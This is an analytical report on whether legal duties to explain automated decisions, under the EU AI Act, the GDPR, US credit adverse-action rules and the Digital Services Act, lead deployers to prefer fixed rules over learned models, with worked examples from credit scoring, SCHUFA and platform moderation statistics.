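The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude from the definition software that filters a database by set criteria and chess programs that evaluate positions with pre-written rules, but include spam filters trained on labelled emails. The guidelines consider how developers built a system as well as how it runs, so a classifier still counts as an AI system after its developers stop updating it.

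The definition of AI also covers some systems with handwritten rules. The guidelines include *expert systems*, which draw conclusions from facts and rules written down by specialists, and give early medical diagnosis programs as an example. But a later passage mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. A benefits program that combines hundreds of legal rules to work out who qualifies might therefore count as AI, even though people wrote every rule.

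It is even less clear whether the definition covers simple statistical models. The guidelines mention "linear or logistic regression methods", which turn weighted factors into a number or a probability, in a passage about systems outside the definition. Lenders have long used logistic regression for credit scorecards, but the passage concerns software that improves or speeds up mathematical optimisation, so they cannot be sure that it exempts scorecards. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised the draft for choosing examples with no obvious logic. The final guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative answer.

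### A benefits office chooses a control

In an invented example, 1,000 households apply for emergency rent grants, and the benefits office can afford 250. Without a grant, 200 of these households will lose their homes. Officials could write a rule that gives three points for rent arrears of more than two months, two for a child under six, and two for a monthly income below 1,000 euros. Households would need five points to qualify. The office could instead train a model on past applications to estimate each household's risk of losing its home.

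Suppose an applicant has arrears of seven weeks, a four-year-old child and an income of 900 euros. Under the points rule, she receives four points and no grant. The office can tell her that arrears of more than two months would have given her seven points. The learned model puts her risk at 22%, below the 30% needed for a grant. The office can run the model again and tell her that arrears of more than two months would have raised her estimated risk to 34%. Either answer could help satisfy the GDPR, provided the office also explains which of her data it used and how.

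Suppose the points rule gives grants to 100 of the 200 households in danger and the learned model gives them to 140. A third option, a short scorecard whose points an algorithm has learned from past cases, reaches 135. The table shows which duties would apply to each option once the Act's high-risk rules take effect.

| Duty | Points chosen by officials | Points learned from past cases | Opaque learned model |
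|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR explanation, if the software in effect decides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act explanation (Article 86) | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Information from the provider (Article 13) | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | No | Unclear | Yes |

The Act would also require an office using the opaque model to assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs and assess its effects on fundamental rights. An office that wanted to be sure of avoiding these duties would let officials choose the points themselves. It would then help 35 fewer households in danger than with the learned scorecard, although applicants could read both sets of points equally easily. In this case the exemption gives the office an incentive not to learn from its data, without making refusals easier to understand.

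The GDPR has no such exemption, because its definition of profiling covers "any form of automated processing" that uses personal data to evaluate somebody, whether officials or an algorithm chose the points. National law may also require public bodies to give reasons. The office could avoid Article 22 by giving officials real responsibility for each decision, but that would not require a fixed rule.

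### Duties that begin in December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. This delays Articles 13 and 15. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the change partly to late technical standards. It also notes that in May 2026 the Commission published only a draft of its guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

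The postponement does not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed.

Article 111(2), also amended, seems to leave the right without practical effect for now. Under this provision, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Someone who is refused a loan today with the help of a learned model therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86. Before the postponement, Smith (2026) had similarly concluded in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither of two early references to the CJEU could yet succeed under that article.

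Under the same provision, a private lender that installs a learned model in November 2027 can keep it outside the high-risk rules as long as it avoids significant changes to the design. The lender therefore has less reason to switch to a fixed rule, but it also has a reason not to redesign a model that has become less accurate. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

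### SCHUFA's simpler score

These duties do not yet apply, so there is no evidence of how deployers behave under them. No published survey appears to cover whether deployers plan to use fixed rules to stay outside the Act. The GDPR is older, and the closest case under it is SCHUFA, which simplified its score while courts were considering how much the company had to explain.

Blasek (2025) counts more than 250 criteria in SCHUFA's older scores for six industries and cites a source that describes over 100 of them as partly hard to explain. In March 2026, SCHUFA began replacing its old basic score with one that consumers can calculate themselves (Fiedler 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). The new score uses twelve criteria, each with published points.

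This supports the idea that pressure to explain can lead a firm to choose a simpler model, but it is weak evidence of substitution. German law already required agencies to show, by a recognised statistical method, that the data in a score helped predict behaviour, so the new score is probably closer to an interpretable model than to a rule that staff invented. Finding out whether it protects lenders and borrowers less well would require comparing how accurately the old and new scores predict missed payments.

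The cause is also uncertain. According to Blasek, SCHUFA says its transparency programme began in 2022, before the CJEU's judgment, and drew on a consumer policy council's advice from 2018. But the Wiesbaden court had sent OQ's case to the CJEU in October 2021, so SCHUFA already knew that it might lose. When the Wiesbaden court ruled in 2025, it told SCHUFA to explain the old score but did not demand a simpler one.

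Publishing the points has not satisfied everyone. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), examines complaints that advice centres received between March and May 2026. Some people could not work out why their rating had fallen, and received only general answers when they asked SCHUFA. One person had more than 300,000 euros available and no debts, and felt harmed by a score of 695. The federation selected particularly striking cases, so they do not show how common such problems are.

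Other people knew what had lowered their scores but thought it should not have counted. They objected to losing points for moving home or switching to a cheaper provider, and one asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Readable criteria gave them something specific to dispute, but also made some feel they had to keep a more expensive contract to protect their score.

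## Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before SCHUFA published its points. If a duty to explain pushes deployers towards controls that are easy to explain, American lending since then should show signs of it.

### What a lender must send

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), amendments in 1976 added a duty to give reasons. Regulation B, which sets out the details, applies this duty to "adverse action", which includes rejecting an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit.

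The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the regulation. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit to a consumer, it must normally send a written notice that either gives specific reasons or explains how to ask for them within 60 days. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

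The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that giving applicants more than four reasons is unlikely to help them. A lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

Like Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the duty to explain a credit refusal requires little more than the main factors. But the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car. A plausible explanation that doesn't match the model therefore breaks the rule. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* links this accuracy requirement to the law's purpose, because without it a lender that refused somebody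 because of their race could blame something innocuous.

The duty to give reasons applies to every technique, including a loan officer's judgement. A lender might avoid the EU AI Act by writing its rules by hand, but it must still explain its refusals. Handwritten rules are the easiest to explain. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy as the reason, and it needs no statistics to identify it.

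A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that relied on a credit score to disclose it, normally with up to four factors that lowered it. Lenders must still give the reasons for the refusal, which may differ from these factors. For example, card balances may have lowered someone's credit score, while the lender refused them because of their income.

### Reading reasons off a scorecard

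Suppose a lender's scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 90. An applicant gets 20 of 60 points for card balances, 15 of 40 for length of credit history and 25 of 30 for recent applications, a total of 60, so the lender refuses credit. The applicant lost 40 points on card balances, 25 on length of history and 5 on recent applications, so card balances are the first reason for the refusal and length of history is the second.

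This simple method compares the applicant with a perfect score. The two methods in the official commentary instead compare the applicant with an average, either of people who scored at or just above the pass mark or of all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

Suppose the average scores of applicants who barely pass are 30 points for balances, 34 for history and 28 for recent applications, while the averages for all applicants are 45, 30 and 25.

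| Factor | Applicant's points | Behind a perfect score | Behind people who just passed | Behind all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 20 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Length of history | 15 | 25 | 19 | 15 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The applicant's biggest weakness compared with people who barely passed is their short credit history. Two honest lenders using the same scorecard could therefore give the same person different main reasons. Which reason they give also affects how useful the notice is. The applicant needs 30 more points and could gain up to 40 by reducing their card balances, but full marks for history would raise their score only to 85, which is not enough to pass.

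Lenders usually learn a scorecard's points from data. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the conventional method, in which the lender sorts each factor into categories and compares how common each category is among people who defaulted and people who repaid. A logistic regression then sets how much each factor counts. A lender that keeps its scorecard is therefore still using a learned model, but one that is interpretable.

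A drawback of the scorecard's simplicity is that someone using 85% of their available credit gets the same value for that factor whether they have a clean fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent missed payments.

### The same question put to a tree model

A *boosted-tree model* adds up the results of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. It can count high card use more heavily against somebody who has also missed payments. But the lender can no longer look up how much high card use lowers a score, because that depends on the rest of the applicant's record.

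Suppose a credit model gives 100 points to people with low card use and no missed payments, 90 to those with only high card use, 80 to those with only a missed payment, and 50 to those with both. The pass mark is 75, so only the last group is refused. To explain a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's score with that of someone who passed, then attributes part of the difference to card use and the rest to the missed payment.

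| Reference applicant | Points behind | Due to card use | Due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low card use, no missed payment | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Low card use, missed payment | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| High card use, no missed payment | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The first row uses Shapley values. Adding high card use to the reference applicant's profile lowers the score by 10 points if it is added first and by 30 if it is added after the missed payment, for an average of 20. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes a method of this kind for credit refusals.

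The main reason is the missed payment in the first and third rows but card use in the second. All three comparisons describe the model correctly. The choice of reference also affects the reasons a scorecard gives, but anyone with the table of points can check those by subtraction. Checking a tree model's reasons requires running the model on combinations of the two records.

Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in a simulation with realistic credit records. One refused applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of their available credit. The missed payment was the main reason for the refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Card borrowing became the main reason when the applicant was compared with people who had passed with more similar payment histories and who used 27% of their credit on average.

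They also distinguish the reason for a score from evidence about risk. In one illustration, people with otherwise identical records have a 10% chance of defaulting, and learning about an applicant's card borrowing raises the estimate to 20%. The odds rise from one default for every nine repayments to one for every four, so the information is valuable. If missed payments on the applicant's record had already revealed the same financial trouble, card borrowing might add little, yet the model could still deduct many points for it. The notice has to explain the score, so a lender can comply fully while naming a factor that adds almost nothing to what it already knows about the applicant.

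### Two circulars come and go

As lenders adopted complex models, the CFPB issued two circulars on the duty to give specific reasons. Circular 2022-03, of May 2022, stated that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that tick the nearest entry on the agency's sample form. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, it would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or goods, not just "purchasing history".

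The circulars were statements of policy and did not create new legal requirements. They made the duty more demanding for models that use unusual data, but their main points were already in Regulation B and its commentary.

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both, along with many other guidance documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so would reduce compliance burdens. It also said that it was cutting back its own enforcement and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", and did not justify it by saying that lenders may give vague or inaccurate explanations. The statute and regulation still apply, and other authorities can enforce them, but a lender with a poor explanation method probably faces less risk of enforcement by the CFPB.

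### What the 2026 rule changed

A more substantial change to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the change covers disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but not the duty to give reasons. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical analysis by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), confirms that the section on notices is unchanged.

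The change may still make the notices less useful. *Disparate-impact* liability applies when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender has no adequate business reason for it, or could meet that need in a less harmful way. Suppose a notice reveals that a model considered where the applicant shops, and this factor mostly lowers the scores of one ethnic group. Under the revised regulation, the Act does not prohibit such effects unless the lender intended the factor as a stand-in for ethnicity, so the applicant learns the true reason but has fewer ways to challenge it.

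According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still impose this liability. Courts may also reject the CFPB's reading. One lawsuit against the rule is pending in Washington. Two organisations filed another in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

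In a separate rule of May 2026, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. This affects researchers more than applicants, because the data could have helped show whether lenders give different reasons after adopting new models.

Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. As Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, banks must also show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes. Unlike the federal duty, these duties apply only when a bank uses AI, so they could give banks a reason to avoid it.

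### Whether explanation tools find the right factors

A lender can lawfully use an opaque model only if it can find out which factors lowered a particular applicant's score. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and two Stanford professors tested whether this can be done. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), they gave seven technology companies the same set of lending models and asked them to identify the factors behind refusals. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, all trained on the credit records of a representative sample of Americans. They also tested freely available tools.

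They checked the answers in two ways. First, if a tool had found the right factors, other applicants with similar values for those factors should also face a high risk of refusal. Second, improving those factors should lower the predicted risk of default more than improving factors picked at random, or factors closely correlated with the right ones.

Some tools passed both checks, even on complex models. Others did no better than picking factors at random, so a lender using one could send applicants reasons that had little to do with the decision. The weak tools also did poorly on simple models, but the gap between the best and worst tools was wider on complex models. Lenders that choose an opaque model therefore have to take more care over how they explain it.

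The accurate tools mostly agreed with each other. When they disagreed about a complex model, it was often because the model treated mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate factors. Grouping these as "mortgage delinquency" removed most of the disagreement. A notice can use a broader description like this, as long as it isn't so broad that it hides the real reason, as "purchasing history" might.

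These results make it plausible that a lender can comply while using an opaque model, but they don't prove it. The company that supplied the data had hidden the names of some factors, so the researchers couldn't test the final step, turning factors into reasons applicants would understand. They could only compare the tools with each other and with simple benchmarks, because they had no record of each model's true reasons. JPMorgan Chase, a large lender, helped fund the project.

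### What lenders give up to keep a model explainable

According to Blattner and Spiess, many lenders have hesitated to adopt machine learning models, or have adopted them "in forms that limit much of their value", because they were unsure whether they could trust the models and comply with the rules. Some developers first decide what explanation they will need, then choose a model that can provide it.

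One common restriction is a *monotonicity constraint*, which lets a factor move the score in only one direction. For example, the developer can require that an extra missed payment never improves an applicant's score, other things being equal. Without this constraint, a tree model might learn from a few unusual customers that four missed payments are better than three, and the lender would struggle to defend a refusal based on that pattern.

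A constraint like this does little harm when the pattern it removes is an accident of the data, and may even make the model more reliable, but it does more harm when the pattern is real. Sudjianto and Burakov built such a pattern into their simulation, where the age of a credit file could count for or against an applicant depending on how much of their credit they used. A model that always had to score older files higher would miss this. Only a test on the lender's own data can show how common such patterns are.

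Simplifying a model by removing suspicious factors can also make it worse. In the FinRegLab study, dropping the few factors that contributed most to differences between groups, as companies recommended, made the models significantly less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches for alternative models that included fairness as a criterion from the start found much better compromises between accuracy and fairness.

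The best indication of what is at stake comes from a later study, FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, which built models from credit records and bank-account data and compared their predictions with what happened to accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. It estimated that machine learning would raise the number of people who qualify at mainstream cut-offs by about 4%. Based on lending in 2023, that increase would mean roughly two million more credit card accounts and 152,000 more mortgages, according to FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025).

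This benefit is larger than Rudin's findings on structured data would suggest, but the two are compatible, because a small improvement in accuracy can move many people across a cut-off when tens of millions apply. A lender would not have to give up the whole 4% to keep its reasons clear, since a tree model with monotonicity constraints is also machine learning and might keep much of the gain. The 4% figure assumes that lenders would approve everyone who newly qualified.

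### Whether the duty held lenders back

The duty to give specific reasons for every refusal did not stop lenders from moving towards models learned from data. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes how scoring models spread over several decades because they were faster, more consistent and better at predicting default than individual employees. The duty applied for most of that time. The report also notes that lenders without such models often rely on yes-or-no rules, which can shut out people who would have repaid.

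Lenders did keep using fixed rules alongside the models. A lender might automatically approve anyone with a credit score of 700 or more, refuse anyone below 600 and look more closely at the rest. It might also refuse everyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever their score. Substitution could be happening in rules like these, which can override a sophisticated model and are very easy to explain. But lenders also use them to save time and limit losses, so the rules alone are weak evidence of why lenders chose them.

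There is better evidence that the duty slowed the move from scorecards to more complex models. FinRegLab, which drew its framework from discussions with large banks, reports that American financial institutions began using machine learning to detect fraud decades ago but moved more slowly in lending decisions, because of "a mix of regulatory and technical considerations". A bank has to send a notice of reasons when it refuses a loan, but generally not when it blocks a single suspicious card payment. This comes close to the ideal comparison, in which the same firm does similar work with and without a duty to explain.

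Fraudsters change their methods quickly, so a simple model becomes outdated sooner in fraud detection than in lending. Banks also usually discover fraud within weeks but can take years to find out whether a borrower will repay, which leaves less recent data for training a new lending model.

Data quality is a particular problem for lending models. Lenders normally see only whether the people they accepted repaid, so a model learns little about those they refused. In 2020, about an eighth of American adults had too little credit history for the most common scoring models. A more complex model cannot do much for them without new information, such as bank-account records. FinRegLab cites better and cheaper data as one reason banks are now more interested in machine learning. Such data would have changed banks' behaviour even if the law had stayed the same.

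Supervisors also oversee the risks that banks take. Developers of lending models have had to show that every relationship in a model has an intuitive and defensible connection with default, a requirement that Blattner and Spiess trace partly to supervisory guidance from 1997. This requirement would favour scorecards and constrained models even if applicants never received reasons. Capital rules, which require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, could have a similar effect at the largest banks. Some banks calculate the required amount using their own risk models, with supervisors' approval. If a bank wants its lending decisions to match those calculations, replacing a familiar model becomes slower and more expensive.

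Comparing banks with other lenders helps to separate these causes. Nonbank online lenders must send the same notices but don't face the same supervision or bank capital rules. If the notices were the main obstacle, both groups should have been equally slow. FinRegLab reports that banks in particular moved slowly. Its *Machine Learning Underwriting Models & Cash-Flow Data* describes financial technology firms and large banks as increasingly using machine learning, new data or both. This suggests that supervision mattered at least as much as the notices. But supervisors also check whether banks' notices are accurate, so the duty may have been stricter in practice for banks. Newer firms also had no old systems to replace.

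Recent changes may provide a better test. In April 2026, the banking regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, and Protiviti, a consultancy, lists the 1997 guidance on credit scoring among the withdrawn documents. The duty to give reasons stayed the same. If banks now adopt complex models much faster, the old guidance was probably a greater obstacle than the notices. But the CFPB cut back its enforcement a year earlier, so banks may also be less worried about sending a poor explanation.

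## Reasons for removing online content

Online platforms owe people reasons far more often than lenders do. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) count 630 million decisions to restrict content or accounts that eight large social media platforms reported in the European Union in the second half of 2025, or about 40 every second. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a statement of reasons for nearly every such decision. If duties to give reasons push deployers away from learned classifiers, the effect should be strong here, because even a small saving on each explanation would add up over so many decisions.

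### When a platform must give reasons

The Council of the European Union's text of Article 17 requires a hosting service to give users reasons when it removes, hides or demotes a post, stops payments for it, or suspends a user's service or account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The duty applies "regardless of why or how" the service imposed the restriction. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's annotated copy of the Act, includes a recital confirming that this covers decisions software makes alone. A platform that replaces a classifier with a word list must still give its users reasons, whereas a bank that replaces a learned model with handwritten rules might leave the scope of the EU AI Act.

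A service doesn't have to send a statement if it has no contact details for the user, and separate provisions apply when an authority orders a removal. Article 17 also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a platform can block much of its spam without giving reasons. The recitals describe this content as material that people spread by manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts.

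Suppose a social network removes a user's photo of a used kitchen knife, posted with the text "Chef's knife, razor-sharp, collection only". The table shows what Article 17 requires and how the network might respond.

| Required information | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| The restriction, where it applies and for how long | "We have permanently removed your post in all EU countries." |
| The facts relied on, including whether somebody reported the post | "We found your post during our own checks." |
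| Any use of automation | "We used automated means to detect your post and to decide what to do." |
| The rule, and why the post breaks it | "Section 4.2 of our terms bans the sale of weapons. Your post offers a weapon for sale." |
| Ways to challenge the decision | "You can complain to us free of charge within six months, use a dispute settlement body or go to court." |

The statement has an entry for every item, but the seller can't tell whether the software reacted to the photo, the words "knife" or "razor-sharp", or something else. The platform could send the same text whether a word list or a neural network had made the decision. The statement names only the norm that was breached, which is the simplest of the six kinds of answer compared earlier.

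The seller could argue that the law requires more. Statements must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and must let people effectively use their right to challenge the decision. A network that matched the word "knife" could easily state exactly what triggered the removal. A network using an opaque classifier could reply that it cannot reasonably be so precise. On that reading, the law would require a fuller explanation from the network using the fixed rule than from the one using the classifier.

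### How statements reach the public

Under Article 24(5), platforms must remove personal data from their statements and send them to the European Commission "without undue delay". The Commission publishes them in the DSA Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023. Each record contains the type of restriction, a broad category of violation and the role of automation, but not the post itself or a link to it. Outsiders can therefore count decisions but not check whether the stated reason fits the post.

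Small companies must give users reasons for removing their content, but they don't have to send copies to the database or publish yearly moderation reports. The public data therefore mostly omits the services least able to afford good classifiers, and those services might be the most likely to rely on word lists.

### What researchers found in the database

The records are often even less informative than the sample statement. Trujillo and colleagues (2026) note that earlier researchers found platforms mostly cited their terms of service without identifying the exact provision. In one of those earlier studies, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) combined a legal analysis with data on 131 million statements from November 2023. They warned that platforms might use the database strategically to show that they comply, according to *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025).

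In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) examined all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. On every platform except X, about 99% or more of decisions were based on the platform's own terms rather than the law. YouTube attached the keyword "other" to about 83% of its statements and explained that it had not finished matching its categories to the database's. None of the platforms filled in the optional field for the content's language.

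The researchers also compared the database with the platforms' own published reports and found large contradictions:

- X labelled none of its statements as automated, although its report attributed 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts to automated means.
- TikTok's report put automatic removals at 45% of non-advertising removals in September 2023, but its database entries for a partly overlapping period put the figure at 95%.
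- Facebook and Instagram reported removing most content automatically but did not label a single decision in the database as fully automated.

Some of these differences may come from definitions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has people check samples of its automated decisions and may count this as human involvement. Trujillo and colleagues do not count it, because no person takes part in the individual decision.

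Drolsbach and Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements from the database's first two months and found that moderation was mostly automated overall, with X as the main exception. TikTok submitted more than 100 million of the statements, over 350 times as many per user as X. Trujillo and colleagues object that pooled results therefore largely describe TikTok.

Papaevangelou and Votta studied 439 million statements from four months and concluded that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and uniformly across Europe. Their best-known figure, 99%, is the share of decisions that applied across the whole EU or European Economic Area, not the share that were automated. TikTok again supplied more than half of the statements.

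The share of decisions counted as automated also depends on the definition used. In the first 100 days, TikTok described 92% of its decisions as fully automated, whereas Facebook and Pinterest described nearly all of theirs as partly automated. The platforms' combined figures imply that software handled about half of all decisions from detection to outcome, almost all of them TikTok's. Including partly automated decisions raises the share to roughly 90%.

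### Automation can mean a rule or a classifier

The database records whether a platform used software to find the content and whether it used software to decide what to do with it, but not what kind of software. A word list and a neural network both count as automated means, so a platform's entries might not change if it replaced all its classifiers with word lists.

The category also includes *hash matching*. A platform stores digital fingerprints, or hashes, of files it has already identified, such as terrorist videos, and compares new uploads with them. Papaevangelou and Votta draw on earlier research that distinguishes matching from prediction, in which a model classifies new material. Platforms mostly use matching to find terrorist and copyrighted content, but may combine automation with human review for hateful posts.

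Hash matching is a fixed rule, and a platform can easily explain its refusals by saying that the upload matches a known file. It cannot recognise a newly filmed video, but it can work very well on copies, which gives platforms a good reason to use it apart from explainability. Even an exact count of fixed rules would therefore not show how many had replaced classifiers.

The platforms' reports give some evidence of the techniques they use. In its first report under the Act, X described a combination of "heuristics and machine learning algorithms" and added that it sometimes acted automatically on a model's output. Facebook's report described AI that typically removes or demotes a post when its confidence that the post breaks the rules is high enough. This implies a score and a threshold, as in a learned classifier. So at least two large platforms were using learned models to make final decisions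 after the duty to give reasons began. Neither description shows what share of decisions came from models rather than simpler rules.

X's figures also allow a rough comparison between decisions that need reasons and decisions that may not. About 95% of its actions on accounts concerned manipulation or spam, some of which probably falls under the exemption, and X automated account actions twice as often as actions on content. A duty to explain could have discouraged automation, but the difference could also arise because spam accounts can often be identified by their behaviour, while a person may need to read an abusive post in context. The figures also combine rules with classifiers, so they don't show which X preferred when it had to give reasons.

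A comparison over time would be better evidence, but the database opened only after the duty began for large platforms. In the database, TikTok's share of fully automated decisions hardly changed, from 92% in late 2023 to 91% in late 2025. No published study appears to have compared how much platforms relied on rules and classifiers before and after the duty began. Approved researchers might be able to do so with internal records, which they can request under Article 40 of the Act, but they have had trouble getting access.

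The available evidence suggests that platforms met most of the demand for reasons with standard wording. A platform that issues hundreds of statements a minute has to generate them from templates, whatever control it uses. Once it has a template for "sale of weapons", explaining a classifier's decision takes no more work than explaining a word list's. The second premise, that fixed rules make reasons easier to supply, is therefore weak here. Platforms also had strong reasons to automate regardless of the Act. Papaevangelou and Votta found that automation was associated with faster action, while TikTok's decisions in France on content detected by people typically took more than 30 days.

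The evidence gives no sign that a duty to give reasons stopped platforms from using learned models. A platform may still have replaced a classifier with a word list for some kinds of content without leaving a trace in the database.

### The duty to report errors

Article 15 of the Act requires all but small companies to report every year on their automated moderation, including its purposes, its safeguards, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Very large platforms must report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. The duty covers all automated means, so a platform that relied on a word list would have to report how often the list was wrong. Article 15 could therefore serve as a model for rules in other fields.

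*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template with three measures. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the system judges correctly, *precision* is the share of flagged cases that break the rules, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking cases that the system flags. Platforms must give separate figures for each type of system, such as each classifier, but the template does not require them to report how many decisions each system made.

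The first reports in this format, due at the end of February 2026, covered the second half of 2025. The table uses the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. Its last column is calculated from the other three.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested cases that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
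| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The calculation works as follows. Let *A* be accuracy, *P* precision, *R* recall, and *s* the share of tested cases that broke the rules. The system misses *s*(1 − *R*) of all cases and wrongly flags *sR*(1/*P* − 1). These two kinds of error together must equal 1 − *A*, so:

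*s* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1/*P* − 1)]

This formula assumes that a platform measured all three figures on the same cases. Snapchat's figures cannot all have come from the same cases, because the formula gives a share above 100%. They may be averages over several systems or countries. In April, Snapchat's owner, Snap, replaced its February report with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026).

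The other results suggest that the platforms tested their systems on very different mixes of posts. Nearly all of TikTok's cases seem to have broken the rules, perhaps because TikTok tested mainly posts that were already under suspicion. Facebook's cases look more like ordinary traffic, where most posts are harmless. Harmful posts were so rare among them that Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed almost half of those posts.

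YouTube's figures for users' content make accuracy look even less useful. If about 1% of the tested cases broke the rules, a system that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. YouTube's recall probably counts only removals made without any human involvement. Otherwise, it would mean that the automated systems caught fewer than two of every 1,000 harmful items. In 2023, YouTube most often had software find the content and a person make the decision, so each of these removals would have counted as a miss.

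Readers cannot use these figures to rank the platforms because the template fixes the names of the measures but lets each platform choose and describe its own method. The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission says that people can now easily compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms. However, a platform's own report and the database can give different totals. YouTube's report lists 29.95 million decisions it took on its own initiative against users' content under its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 0.17 million in the database. Facebook's two totals, 172 million and 184 million,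 were much closer.

Error rates could be compared across platforms only if each platform drew a random sample of ordinary posts, including posts its systems had left alone, and had independent people judge them by the platform's rules. Until then, the figures may be more useful for tracking one platform over time, provided it doesn't change its method.

### Appeals and reversals

Users who think a platform has made a mistake can complain to it for free. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), people appealed 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. This shows that platforms make many mistakes, but the 30% covers only appealed decisions, so it is not the error rate for all decisions.

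A platform can remove posts with high precision and still reverse a large share of the decisions that users appeal. If it removes 1,000 posts with a precision of 96%, 40 of the removals are mistakes. If 30 of those 40 users appeal, along with 70 users whose posts did break the rules, the platform will reverse 30% of the appealed decisions. The reversal rate also leaves out people who never appeal, who are probably the large majority, since eight platforms alone reported 630 million decisions in six months.

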